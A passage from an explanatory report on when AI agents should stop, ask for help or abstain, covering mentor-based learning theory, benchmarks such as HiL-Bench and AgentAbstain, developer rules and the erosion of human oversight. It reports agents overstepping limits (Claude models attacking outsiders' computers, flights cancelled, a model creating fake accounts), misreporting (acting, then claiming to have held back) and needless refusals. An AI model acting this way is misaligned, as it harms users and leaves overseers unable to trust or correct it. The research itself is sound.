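|---|---|---|
| None | −45 points | 0.2% |
| Errors the model can work around | −3 points | 1.7% |
| Errors that should end the task | −37 points | 99.2% |
| Both kinds, and renamed tools | −5 points | 99.6% |

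Training the model either to work around errors or to recognise when to give up did little to improve the other skill. Developers who test only whether an agent recovers from faults could therefore miss that it never gives up. The model trained on both skills learned both, so its high refusal rate didn't come from refusing everything.

These percentages come from a small model on simple tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would make the same mistakes. The patterns did hold up when Lv and colleagues replaced one simulated tool with a real driving-distance service and retrained both versions. The fatal errors in their experiments were also unmistakable, since each came with a message that the tool was not available. The Claude models had to infer from scattered signs that they should stop, and most of those signs appeared only after the models had spent hours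 on their tasks.

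## Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

The Claude models that attacked outsiders' computers worked for hours with nobody to ask. An agent that can reach someone still has to know when to ask, and asking at every step would defeat its purpose. Benjamin Plaut, Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have proved that under certain assumptions an agent can ask less and less often and still avoid irreversible errors. In experiments, though, real agents often ask too late or not at all.

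### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why an agent can need outside help. The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It cannot undo its choice, and it cannot tell from its observations beforehand which action is which.

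Suppose a learning method picks the first action with probability p. If the first action leads to Heaven, the method succeeds with probability p. If the second action does, the probability is 1 − p. One of these numbers is a half or less, so no method can guarantee better than an even chance. If the agent has to get ten such choices right in a row, the best possible guarantee is 1 in 1,024. A cleverer learner can't improve on this, because the agent can only learn where an action leads by taking it, and then it can't go back.

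Most theory of trial-and-error learning assumes that the agent can recover from any error. Some proofs assume that someone occasionally resets the agent, or that it can always return to where it was. Others judge the agent only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent trapped in a permanently bad state does perfectly well, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. Other researchers give the agent advance knowledge, such as a list of dangerous actions. Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor instead of assuming recoverable errors or advance knowledge.

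### Asking when the nearest known state is too far away

The mentor is a person or system that, when asked, shows what it would do in the present state. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was and learns only from the mentor's answers. At each step it does the following:

1. It observes the state, and its default policy proposes an action.
2. It looks through its stored answers for states in which the mentor chose that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
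3. If the distance is more than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the state and the answer.
4. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random moments, in familiar states as well as unfamiliar ones, to improve its default policy.

A state can be familiar for one action and unfamiliar for another. Suppose a robot must walk or crawl depending on the slope, and its mentor has told it to walk at 10 degrees and crawl at 20. The robot asks for help when the nearest slope at which the mentor chose the proposed action is more than 2 degrees away. If the default policy proposes walking at 11 degrees, the robot walks, because the nearest "walk" answer is 1 degree away. If it proposes walking at 14 degrees, the robot asks, because that answer is 4 degrees away. The robot also asks if the policy proposes crawling at 11 degrees, because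 the nearest "crawl" answer is 9 degrees away.

The method relies on an assumption called local generalisation, which is that an answer given in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · (distance between s and s′)

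where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.001 per degree, an answer borrowed from a slope 2 degrees away adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a fatal fall. The default policy can still be wrong, but the threshold limits the extra risk from each mistake to Lε.

The agent needs a reliable measure of distance, though it doesn't need to know L. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a description of the spots that put these two far apart. The Claude incidents show how hard it can be to measure distance reliably, because a detector that compared the text of the tools' outputs would probably have classified the real servers as familiar.

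### Why a mentor is not enough

In the group's first paper on the problem, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, without further assumptions, any agent whose rate of asking shrinks to zero will almost certainly meet catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and local generalisation is true.

Their proof uses roughly this example. Situations fall evenly along a line from 0 to 1, divided here into 100 sections. A separate coin toss for each section has decided which of two actions is safe there, so the agent can't use an answer from one section in any other. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. With L = 1, it adds an average risk of 0.25%.

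An agent that asks ten times in 10,000 steps learns the safe action in at most ten sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and about half its guesses are wrong. The average risk is about 0.11% per step, so the agent's chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is well under 1 in 10,000. An agent that asks more often would do better here, but it would also fail with narrower sections and a longer run, as long as its rate of asking keeps falling.

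### When the agent can stop asking

The example is so hard because the mentor's rule can switch between the two actions any number of times. Real mentors' rules are usually more regular. If the robot knows that the mentor walks on slopes up to some steepness and crawls on steeper ones, it can locate the dividing line fairly well from a few answers.

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when errors are harmless. Specifically, the class has a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two measures of how many independent patterns of answers its rules can produce. With VC dimension, their 2024 proof also assumes that no adversary can choose the situations too precisely. The proof shows that as the run gets longer, the agent's rate of asking approaches zero, as does its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's.

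The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It measures regret, the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus what the agent earned. Let T be the number of steps and n the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the argument goes like this:

- The agent asks at about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random moments. Its default policy then makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes.
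- The threshold ε is T^(−1/(n+1)), and the extra risk from each mistake is in proportion to ε.
- Multiplying the two gives a total extra risk of about T^(−1/(2n+2)).
- Straying irreversibly from the mentor's path can cost the agent the reward of all T steps at most, so regret grows no faster than T times this risk, or T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Covering the space of states to within ε takes about T^(n/(n+1)) more questions, fewer than the agent asks at random. Regret and the total number of questions therefore have the same exponent of T. That exponent is below 1, so both shrink to zero relative to T as T grows.

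### What the exponent means in practice

Dividing by T gives an average regret per step of T^(−1/(2n+2)). The share of steps on which the agent asks follows the same formula.

| Dimensions (n) | Average regret after 10,000 steps | Steps needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 22% | 1 million |
| 3 | 32% | 100 million |
| 10 | 66% | 10²² |
| 100 | 96% | 10²⁰² |

In 10,000 steps, the agent asks for help about 1,000 times in one dimension and about 6,600 times in ten. These figures come from an upper bound and ignore its constants, so a real agent could ask much less often or somewhat more often, but they show how quickly the guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows. A small colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 dimensions, and for an agent that treats each pixel separately, the theorem guarantees practically nothing within any realistic number of steps.

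Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples beforehand, so that it doesn't have to ask for help throughout the whole space of possible situations. That seems the most promising remedy, since real agents are already extensively trained. Reducing a picture to the few features that matter would also help, as long as the encoding kept the feature that makes a situation dangerous. The proof also depends on a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has built.

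The theorem assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, which is optimistic. The captain of Air France 447, for example, probably arrived too late to help. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) accept that a capable mentor can be too expensive or unavailable, and study agents that abstain in unfamiliar situations instead. Abstaining works only if doing nothing is safe, as it is for a robot arm at a table but not for an aircraft without engines.

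### An agent that asked too late

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. In an early experiment, the same group tested whether asking for help could reduce it (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*). They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test. During the test, the agent jumped over the coin and kept running right.

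The researchers let this agent ask for help from a second agent, which had been trained with coins in random places, and tested each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels. When the agent asked because it was unsure which action to take, it reached the coin more often than it did without help. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It did better when it asked because a detector flagged the image as unfamiliar, especially when the detector used the agent's own internal representation of the scene.

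None of these methods beat asking for help at random, which did about as well as the best detector and clearly better than the methods based on uncertainty. Random questions probably helped because some of them came early, before the agent had gone wrong. Any new method for deciding when to ask should have to beat random asking, a comparison that takes almost no effort to run.

Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to see what good timing would look like. One received the raw image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal representation and asked more often when the coin was absent, mostly near ledges. The researchers concluded that the representation didn't include the coin. The agent could succeed in training by running right, so it didn't need to represent the coin. Such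 an agent could follow the mentor algorithm correctly and still miss the change, because the distance it measures would not include the coin, the only thing that had changed.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) have since built a broader benchmark for deciding when to hand control to an expert. The agents in it cannot practise with the expert during training, which makes their task harder than the one the agent faces in the theorem.

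### Whether language models ask at the right moments

Language-model agents can ask for help in plain words, and many have a tool for doing so. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI tested whether agents use such a tool well. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. For instance, a request to count "quick pit stops" didn't specify how quick. A simulated colleague supplied the information when an agent asked about one of these gaps, and replied to any other question that it was irrelevant.

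The table shows the share of gaps that each model never asked about and the share of its questions that addressed no gap.

| | Gaps missed, database tasks | Needless questions, database tasks | Gaps missed, programming tasks | Needless questions, programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
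| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

All four models asked needless questions and also failed to ask necessary ones, so telling them to ask more or less would not fix the problem. With all the information supplied, the models solved 86 to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 5 to 39%. This drop makes the models' judgement look worse than it was, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. On a task with four gaps, a model with a 61% chance of finding each one would find them all in only about 14% of attempts. The simulated colleague may also have rejected some questions that a real one would have welcomed.

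Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know. Opus 4.6 also didn't always ask about the gaps it noticed. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

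Training can make models better at asking for help. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so asking raised the expected reward if the question had more than a 25% chance of being useful. They also gave a final bonus based on the share of gaps found. After training, the model missed fewer gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa, so the model had probably learned something more general than a list of typical database questions. However, each test set had only 30 tasks.

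*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other was the same except for a single change that should have made the agent refuse or ask, such as a broken tool or a contradiction in the instructions. The models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly, but they refused or asked in only 59.1% of the altered ones. They needlessly refused at most 19% of the sound tasks, and probably far fewer, because the 19% includes tasks they attempted and got wrong.

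The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have come out since both studies, so the exact rates are out of date. Models don't always get better at holding back as they become more capable. Successive Claude and Gemini models had improved at it, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become worse at it while getting better at completing tasks.

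Liu and colleagues also recorded what happened each time an agent should have held back.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent refused or asked | 59.9% |
| It took no harmful action but didn't report the problem | 17.8% |
| It carried on as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| It acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare, but it is the most dangerous because the user believes nothing has happened. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output, so better detection would not have been enough.

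The models also refused about as often when a task would change something (63% of cases) as when it only asked for information (62%). Under the switching rule from the first section, an agent should need much less evidence to hold back from cancelling a flight than from writing a summary.

An agent can also ask another AI system for help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a method in which a weaker model keeps estimating its own chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when that seems worth the cost. This worked in simulations as long as the estimates were well calibrated, meaning that the weaker model succeeded about 70% of the time when it put its chance at 70%. An overconfident model would hand the task over too late.

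### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have written rules for these situations. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe how Anthropic wants its models to behave:

- **Pause** before a potentially destructive action, because that is when human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.
- **Ask** without stopping all work if possible, for example by sending a question and continuing with something else, or by making choices that a person can easily see and reverse.
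- **Decline** openly, without passing off a weaker result as a full effort. It is fine to report that a task seems impossible as specified.
- **Prefer conventional action.** Claude should keep a very strong default towards behaving in expected ways, even when its own reasoning seems to favour something unusual.

The preference for conventional action works like a fallback that keeps the agent close to situations whose results people already know. However, an action that is conventional in one setting can be wrong after the setting has changed. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

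OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It also tells them to express uncertainty and control side effects so that mistakes do less harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while taking care over effects on the real world.

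Both companies leave much of the decision to the model's judgement. That is sensible for minor details, because a user who wanted to settle every one would have little need for an agent. But the models in HiL-Bench failed when they filled in missing details themselves, because those details were impossible to guess. A written rule doesn't ensure the right behaviour either. Six months after Anthropic published its constitution, Mythos 5 behaved unconventionally in the British tests by creating fake accounts.

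### Whether the person can still help

All these proposals need a competent person to answer the agent's requests for help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. People who approve many requests in a row stop reading them closely, and those who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it. Newcomers may never acquire that skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, when she observed that a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moment when it fails.

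The decline in review quality can be hard to see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may be overwhelmed long before any particular failure gets past them. Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

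This is a serious problem for the mentor algorithm, which assumes that the mentor's policy never changes. Rare questions count as a success under the theorem, but a mentor who is asked once a month, and only about the strangest cases, gets very little practice. Frequent questions, however, tire people, especially if half are needless, and can overload a whole office, as happened to Waymo's remote staff during the power cut.

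One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. This reply is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection, because much of the direct evidence about AI is self-reported, and the brain measurements they cite come from people writing essays with AI, not supervising agents. The evidence from older kinds of automation is stronger. For example, the copilots of Air France 447 had never practised flying by hand at high altitude.

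Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but point out that an explanation can be wrong, can bias the person reading it, and is of little use to someone too tired to read it. They answer the objection that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could make models worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accepts that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, and recommends deliberate spending on training people and a debate about which skills are worth the expense.

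Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies such as having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating staff, and having people regularly do the work without AI. Several of these still work when the reviewer's attention has slipped. But users may dislike the extra effort, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

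They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to check whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 requests a day and one request in 1,000 contains a serious error. In a month of 20 working days, the reviewer would see about two real errors, too few to measure attention. If the employer planted two more each day, the reviewer would see 40 planted errors in a month, and catching 30 would give a measured detection rate of 75%, give or take about 13 points. The employer could then order a break or retraining before a real error got through. But the employer could easily use the same record to rank staff, and reviewers who knew that might learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.
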